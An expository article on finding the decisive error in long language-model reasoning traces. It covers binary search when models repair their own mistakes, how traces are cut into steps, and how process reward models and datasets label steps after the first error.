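# Self-correction in long reasoning traces and the search for the decisive error

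## Long reasoning traces and the search for the step that went wrong

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. The written record for one problem, from the question to the final answer, is called a trace. In a trace for a hard mathematics problem, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and returns to an idea it had dropped. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

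Reading through a trace to find the error that led to a wrong answer is slow. Binary search can find a fault in a long sequence with very few tests, provided that everything after the fault is also faulty. Short calculations mostly meet this condition, but the traces of reasoning models often don't, because the models correct some of their own mistakes.

### Cutting a trace into steps

To locate an error in a long reasoning trace, the trace must first be divided into steps. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models act as jurors on a trace, and each must be able to cite a specific step when it alleges a defect. Most researchers split the trace at every blank line. This rule is crude but has some basis. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that blank lines tend to fall at natural breaks in the meaning. The rule works less well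 when a model uses single line breaks, or when it writes code or several lines of algebra with blank lines between them. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

Other researchers divide traces into steps differently. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object that splitting at blank lines separates connected thoughts and produces too many steps, so they removed the line breaks and had a language model divide the text by meaning. Some studies treat each sentence as a step. *TRACES* (2026) sorts the methods into four families and finds no agreed definition of a step in the literature.

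The number of steps in a trace depends on how a step is defined. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) treated each paragraph as a step and counted 177,687 steps in 931 traces, or about 190 per trace, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. When they split a sample of 100 traces by sentence instead, they got about 1.63 times as many steps. "One error in every fifty steps" can therefore mean quite different things in studies that define steps differently. A single paragraph may also contain both a slip and its correction, and a checker who looks only at the working as it stands at the end of each paragraph will miss the slip.

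### Why a verdict on the answer is not enough

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model states that the launch was in 1992 and correctly subtracts 1992 from 2025, but the telescope was launched in 1990. Marking the answer wrong does not show that the error is in the earlier step, and neither does examining the last line closely.

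*CausalOPD* (2026) points out that a model may reach a correct answer through invalid inferences, so judging the answer alone reveals little about where the reasoning failed. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that labelling individual steps often exposes errors that the final answer conceals.

Developers who know the earliest bad step in a trace can keep the good prefix (the question and the trace up to a given step) and have the model redo only the rest. They also need examples with the bad steps marked to train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a trace.

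Human readers want to know which step went wrong because they cannot check everything. *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they review traces sometimes or often. Several complained of length and repetition. Four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or went back to revise something. The sample is small and consists mostly of researchers and engineers, but the complaint is easy to believe because later lines in a trace may cancel earlier ones.

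The same project also shows why finding the origin of an error is more useful than listing every wrong step. The researchers built a detector that, when it finds an error in one step, also flags every step that depends on it. In one trace it flagged 18 consecutive steps because of one earlier statement about sums of consecutive integers, which it had wrongly marked as an error. A reader who knew the source of the flags would have had to check only that statement instead of all 18 steps.

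### Binary search and the condition it needs

If a derivation of 1,000 steps has a conclusion known to be wrong, a reader who checks each step in order from the start may need 1,000 checks to find the error. The average is about 500 if the error is equally likely to be at any step.

In a 1,000-step derivation, a binary search first checks whether the working up to step 500 is free of error. If it is, the error must lie in steps 501 to 1,000; otherwise, it lies in steps 1 to 500. The checker repeats the procedure on the remaining half and narrows the search to a single step in at most 10 tests. In general, a derivation of $n$ steps needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ tests, so doubling the length adds only one. Splitting a trace into sentences rather than paragraphs gives a reader going in order some 63% more units to check, but adds at most one test to a binary search.

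These figures count the tests but not the work each one takes. Binary search saves little work if the only way to judge the first 500 steps is to read all of them. It is useful when a checker can test a prefix as a whole rather than line by line.

Software developers have worked this way for years. When a feature that used to work stops working, somebody has to find which of a long series of small changes is responsible. The tool git bisect picks a version near the middle of the suspect range, the developer (or a script) runs it and reports "good" or "bad", and the tool halves the range. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) shows a search over 10,928 revisions of the Linux kernel that takes roughly 14 tests. Couder explains that a problem is much easier to understand and fix properly when only a very small set of changes is under suspicion.

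Couder also states that the calculation assumes there is one first bad change, every version descended from it is bad, and every other version is good. A property that stays true once it becomes true, as badness does here, is called monotone. Monotonicity lets the checker discard half of the range without checking it. A "good" result at step 500 rules out errors in steps 1 to 499 only if no such error could have disappeared by step 500.

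Researchers have applied binary search to mathematical reasoning. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives a small example in which the first wrong step is the third. A standard binary search starts at the fifth step and finds the error in three tests. A version that chooses its starting point based on the question's difficulty starts at the third step and needs two. Avoiding a test saves substantial computation, because each one requires a model to complete the solution several times from the step being tested.

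The assumption was reasonable for the older style of model output, which was a short, linear chain of steps. Each step builds on the ones before it, and Yang and colleagues observe that once such a model makes a mistake, all the following steps are likely to be wrong. In long traces, however, they write that correct and incorrect steps often alternate.

### A trace that goes wrong and recovers

The following trace is short enough to check by hand. The question is how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The method is to add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtract the number of multiples of 15, which the sum counts twice.

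| Step | What the model writes | What it now relies on | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3. | 33 | sound |
| 2 | There are 20 multiples of 5. | 33, 20 | sound |
| 3 | There are 7 multiples of 15. | 33, 20, 7 | broken |
| 4 | So the answer is 33 + 20 − 7 = 46. | 33, 20, 7, 46 | broken |
| 5 | Wait, 15 × 7 is 105, so there are 6. | 33, 20, 6 | sound |
| 6 | So the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | 33, 20, 6, 47 | sound |

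The third column shows the active derivation, which is what the model still relies on at that step, excluding anything it has retracted. A trace is sound at a step if its active derivation contains no error there, and broken if it does. The mistaken 7 stays in the trace to the end, but the model does not rely on it after step 5.

Step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step in the trace. The point between steps 2 and 3, where the trace goes from sound to broken, is called a crossing. Step 4 contains a candidate answer, meaning an answer that appears before the final one. Its arithmetic is correct, but its result is wrong because it uses the 7.

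Step 5 is a repair because it corrects the error and makes the trace sound again. It is also an instance of reflection, in which a model re-examines what it has already written. Reflection can occur without repair, as when a model confirms a correct result or misses the mistake in a wrong one. Researchers define reflection in different ways. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) count everything between two successive candidate answers as reflection, while Chen, Wu and colleagues distinguish checking a result from working out why an attempt failed and from changing strategy. Step 5 also involves a little backtracking, since the model drops the reasoning that led to 46 and resumes from the counts of 33 and 20.

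The final answer, 47, is right, so step 3 was a harmless error, a wrong step that does not change the final answer. An error can also be harmless without being repaired, as it would have been if the model had remarked in passing that 15 × 8 is 125 and never used the figure. If the model had stopped at step 4, the same text in step 3 would have been the decisive error, the one that accounts for the wrong outcome.

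The last column of the table shows that the working is sound at steps 1 and 2, broken at steps 3 and 4, and sound again at steps 5 and 6, so the pattern is not monotone. A checker who assumed it was monotone would find the working sound at step 6 and wrongly conclude that it was sound at the five earlier steps too. If they tested at step 3 instead, they would mistakenly predict a wrong final answer. In a longer trace that ends in a wrong answer, the halving procedure would still find a step where the working goes from sound to broken, but it might not be the first such step or the one that led to the wrong answer.

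### Where such traces came from

Traces of this kind became common from late 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced the model o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when one was not working. The announcement gave few details of the training.

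The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied more of them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model named R1-Zero, its researchers used problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the working and the answer in the required format, and the reasoning itself could take any form. The training method then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of its group:

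$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the model more likely to write that way again. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The six-step trace above would get the same +1.7 as a trace without a mistake. This kind of reward doesn't discourage mistakes that the model later corrects, and it encourages rechecking wherever that makes a correct final answer more likely.

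During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. The researchers also saw a sudden increase in its use of the word "wait". In their best-known example, the model stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes that this is an "aha moment", and goes back to the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders.

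Some self-reflection was probably present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 mathematics questions and found that its responses already contained a fair amount of self-reflection, including "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

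Outsiders can study this only where they can read the traces. When OpenAI launched o1, it chose to show users a model-written summary and hide the raw text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and wanting to keep the raw reasoning available for monitoring, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Its current documentation still offers developers at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature in its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summaries, and the newest models return no thinking text by default.

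A summary is of little use for locating errors. A summary of the six-step trace might include only that the model subtracted the multiples of 15 and got 47, leaving out both the slip and the repair. Most published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and whose traces are complete. All eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, including DeepSeek-R1, are open-weight. It is mainly the developers of the strongest closed models who can count how often those models go wrong and recover within a trace.

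## What binary search guarantees when errors can be repaired

A checker who stops at step 8 of a 16-step trace and asks whether the reasoning has gone wrong could mean that the text so far contains a mistake, that the working the model still relies on contains one, or that the model has become less likely to reach the right answer. In a trace with repairs, only the first condition is sure to stay true once it becomes true, but binary search saves no reading when checking for it.

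### What a checker can ask about a prefix

In their work on training process reward models, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write $\tau_{:t}$ for the prefix that ends at step $t$. They give it the label $y(\tau_{:t}) = 1$ if it contains a logical error and 0 if it does not. A step is an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Adding text to a prefix cannot take away an error that is already there, so

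$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t}).$$

The label is monotone by definition, even if the model later corrects its mistakes. In the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 because the mistaken 7 remains in the trace. Jia and colleagues restrict their main argument to reasoning without self-correction. They label the whole trace by its final answer, and the six-step trace would be labeled 1 based on its text but 0 based on its answer.

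A binary search on this label would find the first error, but it would save no reading, because each test requires reading the whole prefix and a reader who checks the steps in order finds the first error along the way. If that error is at step 3, a reader who checks in order stops after three steps, while one who completes the test at step 8 reads five more unnecessarily. If it is at step 12, both have to read at least 12 steps.

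The model that Jia and colleagues trained gives an error probability for every prefix in a single pass over the solution, so binary search would save no tests. One of their examples is a four-step solution to the problem of finding the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The four scores are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. The jump comes at step 3, where the solution uses the factor 2 twice although the integers must be distinct. The score falls between steps 1 and 2 even though the true label cannot fall, so an estimate of a monotone property need not be monotone. The final answer, 14, is correct (3, 4 and 7 multiply to 84 and add up to 14), but the label for the whole solution is still 1 because it records only that an error occurred.

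It may be easier to test whether the active derivation is broken, although this property is not monotone, as the repair in the six-step trace showed. A checker at step 6 needs to examine only the 33, 20, 6 and 47 that the model now relies on, not the abandoned 7 and 46, provided there is some way to tell which results the model has abandoned. This is also closer to software testing, where running a version of a program shows how that version behaves, and a bug that has already been fixed doesn't show up.

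The chance of reaching the right answer is not monotone either. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this chance the potential of a prefix and estimate it by letting the model finish the solution 128 times from the same point. They took problems from the 2024 AIME that a model solved only some of the time and kept the traces that ended correctly. Even among these, most did not have a monotone potential:

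| Model | Reasoning model? | Traces with monotone potential | Traces with a sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | no | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 42% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 15% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | 17% | 40% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | yes | 15% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 36% | 18% |

Some small dips will be sampling noise, since 128 continuations leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the true chance is near one half. Noise of that size does not explain the sharp drops, which Bachmann and colleagues often trace to tangents, approaches that look promising and then lead to a dead end or a wrong answer. A dead end need not contain any false statement, so the chance may fall where there is no error. The chance can also rise without a repair, as in some traces where it stays near zero until the model guesses the right answer at the end.

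Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of the traces that end correctly never falls, but the potential can still fall in many of those traces. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of answering correctly, and after ten steps half of its traces have an 80% chance and the other half have a 20% chance. Four fifths of the correct answers will come from the better half, so the average potential among the correct traces is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, up from 0.5. Yet one in five correct traces dropped from 50% to 20%. A binary search works on one trace at a time, and the result about the average doesn't rule out a fall in that trace.

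### A search that needs no sorted order

Binary search still guarantees something about the state of the active derivation, which is the most useful of these properties for finding an error. Textbooks usually present binary search as a way to find a value in a sorted list. Netty van Gasteren and Wim Feijen objected to this in a 1995 note, *The Binary Search Revisited*. *A Survey of Binary Search*, written by a teacher, reports that they considered the usual comparison with finding a word in a dictionary a major educational blunder.

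Van Gasteren and Feijen start from a relation $\Phi$ that holds between the left end $l$ and the right end $r$ of a range. The search narrows the range while keeping the relation true, until the two ends are neighbours. It needs only one condition, which is that any point $m$ between the ends can take the place of one of them:

$$l \,\Phi\, r \ \text{ and }\ l < m < r \quad\Rightarrow\quad l \,\Phi\, m \ \text{ or }\ m \,\Phi\, r.$$

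The recommended teaching example is a list, in any order, whose first and last entries differ. The task is to find two neighbouring entries that differ. The middle entry must differ from at least one end, so the search can always continue in a half whose ends differ.

For a trace, let $l \,\Phi\, r$ mean that the trace is sound at step $l$ and broken at step $r$. A step tested between them can replace $l$ if it is sound, or $r$ if it is broken. Either way, $\Phi$ still holds between the new endpoints, whatever the pattern of errors and repairs.

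Let $s(t)$ be 0 if the trace is sound at step $t$ and 1 if it is broken, with the question counted as step 0. The trace is sound at the question, so $s(0) = 0$. If the final answer is wrong, then $s(n) = 1$, because the answer belongs to the active derivation. The search starts with $l = 0$ and $r = n$. While $r - l > 1$, it tests the step $m = \lfloor (l + r)/2 \rfloor$, then moves $l$ to $m$ if $s(m) = 0$ and moves $r$ to $m$ if $s(m) = 1$. After either move, $s(l) = 0$ and $s(r) = 1$ still hold, and a gap of $g$ steps has shrunk to at most $\lceil g/2 \rceil$. After at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ tests, the gap is 1. The trace is then sound at step $l$ and broken at step $l + 1$, so this is a crossing.

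The argument does not depend on the steps that the checker did not test, so the guarantee holds however many repairs the trace contains. For the same reason, the guarantee does not specify which crossing the search will find. If a trace starts sound, ends broken and recovers $k$ times in between, it has $k + 1$ crossings from sound to broken, and the search may stop at any of them.

A search for crossings can also miss an error that overlaps with another. Suppose a model makes one error at step 3 and an unrelated one at step 5, then corrects only the first at step 6. The active derivation is broken from step 3 to the end, so the only crossing is at step 3. No search for crossings can find the error at step 5, which survives into the answer, because the derivation was already broken when the model made it.

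### Three traces of sixteen steps

The next three traces each have 16 steps and end in a wrong answer. In every trace, the model makes at most one error at a time. Each search begins with the question as its sound end and step 16 as its broken end.

| Trace | Broken at steps | Tests, in order | Step returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–5 and 12–16 | 8 sound, 12 broken, 10 sound, 11 sound | 12 |
| B | 3–9 and 14–16 | 8 broken, 4 broken, 2 sound, 3 broken | 3 |
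| C | 3, 7–9 and 14–16 | 8 broken, 4 sound, 6 sound, 7 broken | 7 |

In trace A, the model makes an error at step 3 and repairs it at step 6. The trace is sound at step 8, so the checker discards the first half, including the repaired error. The trace is broken at step 12, which leaves steps 9 to 12. It is sound at steps 10 and 11, so the search returns step 12, where the model makes the error it never repairs.

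The model in trace B also makes an error at step 3, but it doesn't correct it until step 10. Step 8 is therefore broken, and the checker discards everything after it, including the error at step 14 that reaches the final answer. Step 4 is also broken, step 2 is sound, and step 3 is broken, so the search returns step 3, an error the model corrected long before the end.

In trace C, the model makes an error at step 3 and repairs it immediately, makes another at step 7 and repairs it at step 10, then makes a third at step 14 that it never repairs. The trace is broken at step 8, so the checker again keeps the first half. It then finds the trace sound at steps 4 and 6 but broken at step 7, so the search returns step 7, which is neither the first error nor the one that was never repaired.

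Each search took four tests and ended with a sound step followed by a broken one. A checker who had only those results couldn't tell which of the three cases had occurred. The outcome can also depend on details unrelated to the surviving error. If the model in trace B had made its repair at step 8 instead of step 10, the first test would have come out sound. The search would then have tested steps 12, 14 and 13 and returned step 14.

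### The odds of reaching the unrepaired error

Numerical analysts use the same procedure, called bisection, to solve equations. They start with one point where a function is negative and another where it is positive, then halve the interval until they close in on a root, where the function is zero. If the function crosses zero several times, the odd-numbered roots correspond to a trace going from sound to broken, and the even-numbered roots to repairs. Benjamin proved in *The Bisection Method* that the probability of ending at an even-numbered root is zero for any continuous joint distribution of the roots. Likewise, the search never reports a repair in a trace as the fault.

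The encyclopedia article *Bisection method* also gives a result that Corliss published in 1977. If $2k + 1$ roots fall independently and uniformly in the interval, bisection finds each odd-numbered root with probability $1/(k+1)$. So if the breaks and repairs in a long trace were distributed this way, the search would find the unrepaired error half the time with one repair and a quarter of the time with three.

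There is no reason to expect breaks and repairs in real traces to be spread so evenly, and the search's reliability depends heavily on how long an error lasts before the model repairs it. Suppose a 1,000-step trace breaks for good at step 950 and contains one earlier error that the model repairs. The search tests steps 500, 750, 875, 937 and a few more close to the break. The earlier error diverts the search only if one of those tests lands while the error is still active. If the error lasts 5 steps, this happens for fewer than 3% of the steps where it could begin, compared with about 69% if it lasts 300 steps. Binary search is therefore fairly safe when the model corrects errors quickly, but quite unsafe when it carries a mistaken assumption through much of the trace before dropping it.

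More tests can help, but certainty requires many of them. To confirm that step 12 in trace A is the last crossing, the checker must also test steps 13, 14 and 15, because the trace could have recovered at any of them and broken again. To confirm that a crossing is the first, the checker must test every earlier step, because any untested step could be a lone broken one like step 3 in trace C. In the worst case, this takes no fewer tests than going through the trace in order.

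A weaker assumption than monotonicity recovers some of the saving. If every broken stretch lasts at least $L$ steps, testing every $L$-th step cannot miss one. The checker tests these steps in order until it finds a broken one. The trace can change state only once between that step and the sound one tested just before it, so an ordinary binary search between them finds where the trace first breaks. This takes at most $\lceil n/L \rceil + \lceil \log_2 L \rceil$ tests, or 26 for a trace of 1,000 steps with $L = 50$. A slip that the model corrects within a step or two violates the assumption, but a checker who cares only about long-lived errors may accept missing it.

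### When both ends are sound

If a trace ends with a sound derivation and the right answer, the checker has no broken endpoint from which to start a binary search. Such a trace has as many repairs as crossings, possibly zero of each. Suppose a 16-step trace is broken only at steps 3 to 5. A checker who searches anyway, halving towards the end, will test steps 8, 12, 14 and 15, find them all sound, and may wrongly conclude that the model made no mistakes.

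If a test happens to land on step 4, the checker has a broken step with a sound one on either side. Searching between the question and step 4 then finds the break at step 3, and searching between step 4 and step 16 finds the repair at step 6. Software developers also search for repairs. The manual for the version-control system Git explains how to relabel the two states in git bisect as "broken" and "fixed" to find the change that fixed a bug.

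A right answer does not prove that the derivation is sound at the end. The four-step solution that used the factor 2 twice reached the right answer, 14, but the error was never corrected. The solution has the sound start and broken end that binary search needs, but a checker who looks only at the answer would have no reason to run the search.

Software developers face a similar problem when the history of a program splits into branches. According to the Git manual, a user starts a search by naming one version that contains the bug and one known to come from before the bug was introduced. A version that merely works is not enough, because someone may already have fixed the bug in it. Couder gives an example of how a fixed version can mislead a search. The main branch runs from version A to version G, and a second branch splits off after D with versions H, I and J. The bug enters at B. A developer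 fixes it at F on the main branch, but nobody fixes it on the second branch.

Now suppose someone marks G as good and J as bad. A plain search discards every ancestor of a good version, including B, so it considers only H, I and J and wrongly identifies H as the source of a bug that H inherited. To prevent this, git bisect first tests D, the version where the branches separate. D is bad, so the tool stops and reports that someone fixed the bug between D and G. Git can make this check because it records where every branch begins. The text of a trace has no such record, so a reader has to work out which earlier results the model has dropped.

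### Reasoning as a graph with deletions

In an appendix, Jia and colleagues describe what such a record might look like. They represent the state of the reasoning at any moment as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow from one node to another means that the model derived the second from the first. The graph contains an error if some node is false or does not follow from the nodes that point to it. Writing $y(G)$ for the label of a graph, they state that

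$$G_1 \subseteq G_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y(G_2) \ge y(G_1).$$

If the model only adds nodes and arrows, the graph at each step contains the previous one, so the ordinary monotone rule for prefixes follows. When the model reconsiders, it may delete nodes, and then the later graph no longer contains the earlier one. The rule still holds whenever one graph contains the other, but it no longer covers every pair of steps in the trace.

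In the six-step trace, the graph at step 4 holds the counts 33, 20 and 7, with arrows from all three to the answer 46. Step 5 deletes the 7 and the 46 and adds a 6. The rule does not apply to steps 4 and 5, since neither graph contains the other. It does apply to steps 2 and 5, because the 33 and 20 from step 2 are still there at step 5. A checker who finds the graph sound at step 5 can therefore infer that it was sound at step 2.

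The rule needs one more condition than Jia and colleagues give it, because later steps can justify a previously unsupported conclusion, though they cannot make a false statement true. If a model asserts a result without justification and proves it ten steps later, the new arrows add the missing support without deleting anything, and the label drops from 1 to 0. The rule is safe only if later steps never add support to earlier nodes, or if the checker does not count a missing justification as an error. Deletion can also break a sound derivation, for example when a model retracts a correct count but keeps a total based on it, which leaves the total without support.

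Under that condition, knowing where the deletions are would be very useful for locating errors. Suppose a checker knows that the model in trace C retracted material only at steps 4 and 10. From step 10 onward the graph only grows, so once the trace is broken, it stays broken. The checker tests step 10 and finds it sound, then finds step 13 sound and step 14 broken. These three tests identify step 14 as the unrepaired error with certainty, whereas the plain search used four tests and returned step 7.

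Jia and colleagues propose a related use for their scorer. For each step, someone would build the graph, write out its contents as an ordinary solution without the retracted parts, and have the model score that text. A drop in error probability from one step to the next would mean that the later step improved the reasoning, while a rise would mean that it introduced an error or made one worse. They offer this as a conceptual extension and did not test it. They also leave open how to build the graphs. This may be the hardest part, because it requires deciding what each "wait" in a trace retracts, and a wrong decision would change which steps count as sound.

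### When the checker misjudges a step

The crossing guarantee assumes that every verdict is correct. In trace A, if the checker mistakenly judges step 10 to be broken, the search tests step 9, finds it sound and returns step 10. That step and its neighbours are all sound, so the result isn't a crossing. The more verdicts a search needs, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten verdicts in a search over 1,000 steps are right about 35% of the time.

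The obvious remedy is to repeat each test and take the majority verdict, and there is a well-developed theory of how many tests this requires. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, model the problem with $n$ coins, sorted so that the probability of heads never falls from one to the next. The aim is to find where that probability passes a chosen value, give or take $\varepsilon$. Earlier work had shown that this takes on the order of $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ flips, and their algorithm comes close to the smallest possible number.

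In the simplest case each verdict is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. The number of tests is then roughly

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1 - H(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon)}, \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

apart from smaller terms. The denominator measures how much information one unreliable verdict carries. For a trace of 1,000 steps, a checker who is right 70% of the time needs about 84 tests instead of 10, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 343. At that point it would often be simpler to read the trace.

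The theory also assumes that errors are independent. Repeating a test helps if the checker is wrong by chance, but a model may misunderstand a step in the same way every time. Developers who find that they mislabelled a version can at least recover without starting again. The Git manual describes how to save the search log, remove the wrong entry and replay the rest.

Repairs violate the other assumption, that the coins are sorted, because the probability of a "broken" verdict rises when the model makes an error and falls when the model corrects it. Gretta and Price's algorithm depends on this order because it uses each verdict to update the probability of every position on either side of the tested step. Plain halving with enough repeated tests at each midpoint does not need the coins to be sorted. If the verdicts are independent and mostly correct, it will very probably end at a real crossing,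 but in trace B that crossing is still step 3.

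## Labelling steps that come after the first error

A binary search for a crossing depends on judging whether the trace is sound at certain steps. Researchers usually check these judgments against step labels assigned by people or by a strong model. The labels in the best-known datasets stop at the first error, so they don't record repairs.

### The first-error convention

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In the phase that produced most of the data, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative, so later steps in those solutions have no label.

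Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare training a scorer on step labels with training it only on whether the final answer is correct. Stopping at the first error kept the comparison simple, because both kinds of training data then carry the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. It also kept the amount of labelling work similar. When there is no answer to check against, they point out, judging a whole solution amounts to finding its first mistake anyway. Neither reason implies that every step after the first mistake is wrong.

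They scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Suppose such a scorer gave steps 3 and 4 of the six-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5 a probability of 0.1 each, and the other four steps 0.95 each. The trace would score about 0.008, compared with 0.74 if all six steps were at 0.95, and the repair at step 5 could not raise the score again.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the convention to evaluation. It has 3,400 solutions, and a model must name the earliest wrong step in each or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the first error because they considered the correctness of later steps "ambiguous or debatable". If a solution gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong results. The solutions came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models and averaged between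 five and nine steps, so the test contains little of the long back-and-forth of reasoning models' traces.

### Two rules for the later steps

Yang and colleagues settle the ambiguity with two rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, even if its own reasoning is valid. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right. The six-step trace gets different labels under the two conventions:

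| Step | What the model writes | First-error convention | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 multiples of 3 | right | right |
| 2 | 20 multiples of 5 | right | right |
| 3 | 7 multiples of 15 | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | the answer is 46 | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | corrects the 7 to 6 | wrong | right |
| 6 | the answer is 47 | wrong | right |

The third column follows the common practice of assuming that every step after the first error is wrong. PRM800K itself would leave steps 4 to 6 blank.

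In a longer example from Yang and colleagues, a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 it divides 2.5 by 4 instead of 4 by 2.5, which gives a runner named Briana a speed of 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using that speed at step 6 and confirms the ranking at step 7. At step 8 it recalculates, inverts the division again and declares the calculations correct. It doesn't notice the mistake until step 9, when it moves Briana into second place. OpenAI's o1, which assigned the labels, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and the other seven right. Steps 7, 8 and 9 all begin with "wait", so a reader who took the first "wait" as a sign of recovery would have placed the repair at step 7, two steps too early.

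The two rules do not cover a step that neither uses the mistake nor corrects it. Yang and colleagues prompted o1 to mark a step after an error as wrong unless it brings a correction or a new idea. By contrast, *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong only if it makes a new error, takes an earlier one as a premise or reinforces a mistaken line of reasoning.

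This choice can change what a binary search finds. Suppose a model does the same calculation in a different order. It starts with the mistaken 7, counts 33 and 20 correctly, and then answers 46. Under the prompt for o1, all four steps are labelled wrong, so a search tests steps 2 and 1 and correctly returns step 1. Under the rule of Zhao and colleagues, the labels are wrong, right, right, wrong. The search tests steps 2 and 3, finds both labelled right, and returns step 4, whose only error comes from the 7. A dataset for testing binary search therefore needs labels that describe the state of the active derivation at each step, rather than labels that grade each step on its own merits.

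### How scorers handle self-corrected solutions

Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions, all of which ended in the right answer. In one set, every step was right. In the other, each solution contained a mistake that a later step corrected. The table gives the share of solutions that each reward model judged correctly.

| Scorer | Error-free | Self-corrected |
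|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Self-corrected solutions are probably longer, which might explain part of the drop. Even so, Math-Shepherd rejected almost three quarters of the solutions that corrected an error and reached the right answer. Anyone using it to check whether a trace is sound would often see the trace marked as unsound long after the error had been corrected.

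The researchers then trained their own scorer on 1.7 million samples that o1 had labelled under the two rules. They tested it on the steps of 800 solutions using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of steps it called right that were right) with recall (the share of right steps it recognised). Their scorer reached 0.828, and the best of the other scorers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached 0.768.

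The gap matters more than it looks because a scorer can get a fairly high F1 here without finding many errors. The published figures imply that at most about 62% of the steps were correct, so labelling every step correct would give an F1 of up to 0.76. If 61% were correct, the Qwen scorer caught only about 12% of the wrong steps, while the new one caught about 78%.

The new scorer had an advantage, though, because it was trained on o1's labels under the same rules that defined the test. Both o1 and human annotators contributed to the test labels. When people reviewed the labels of different models, they accepted 96.3% of o1's, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The reviewers saw the correct answer and each model's verdict and reasons, so they were more likely to agree with the model than if they had labelled the steps themselves.

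Another experiment suggests that labels after the first error are only modestly useful for choosing between finished solutions. Yang and colleagues trained a second scorer on the same solutions, each cut off at its first error. Each scorer then picked the best of 64 attempts at every problem. On 500 mathematics problems, the scorer trained with full labels picked a correct solution 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the scorer trained on truncated solutions. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the two scorers differed by one problem. Picking a good solution does not require knowing exactly where a bad one failed, so this result does not establish how much the extra labels help with locating errors.

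### What annotators found in DeltaBench

The largest human effort to label long traces is DeltaBench, which He, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* Its 1,236 traces come from three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and average 4,418 tokens. The questions cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning.

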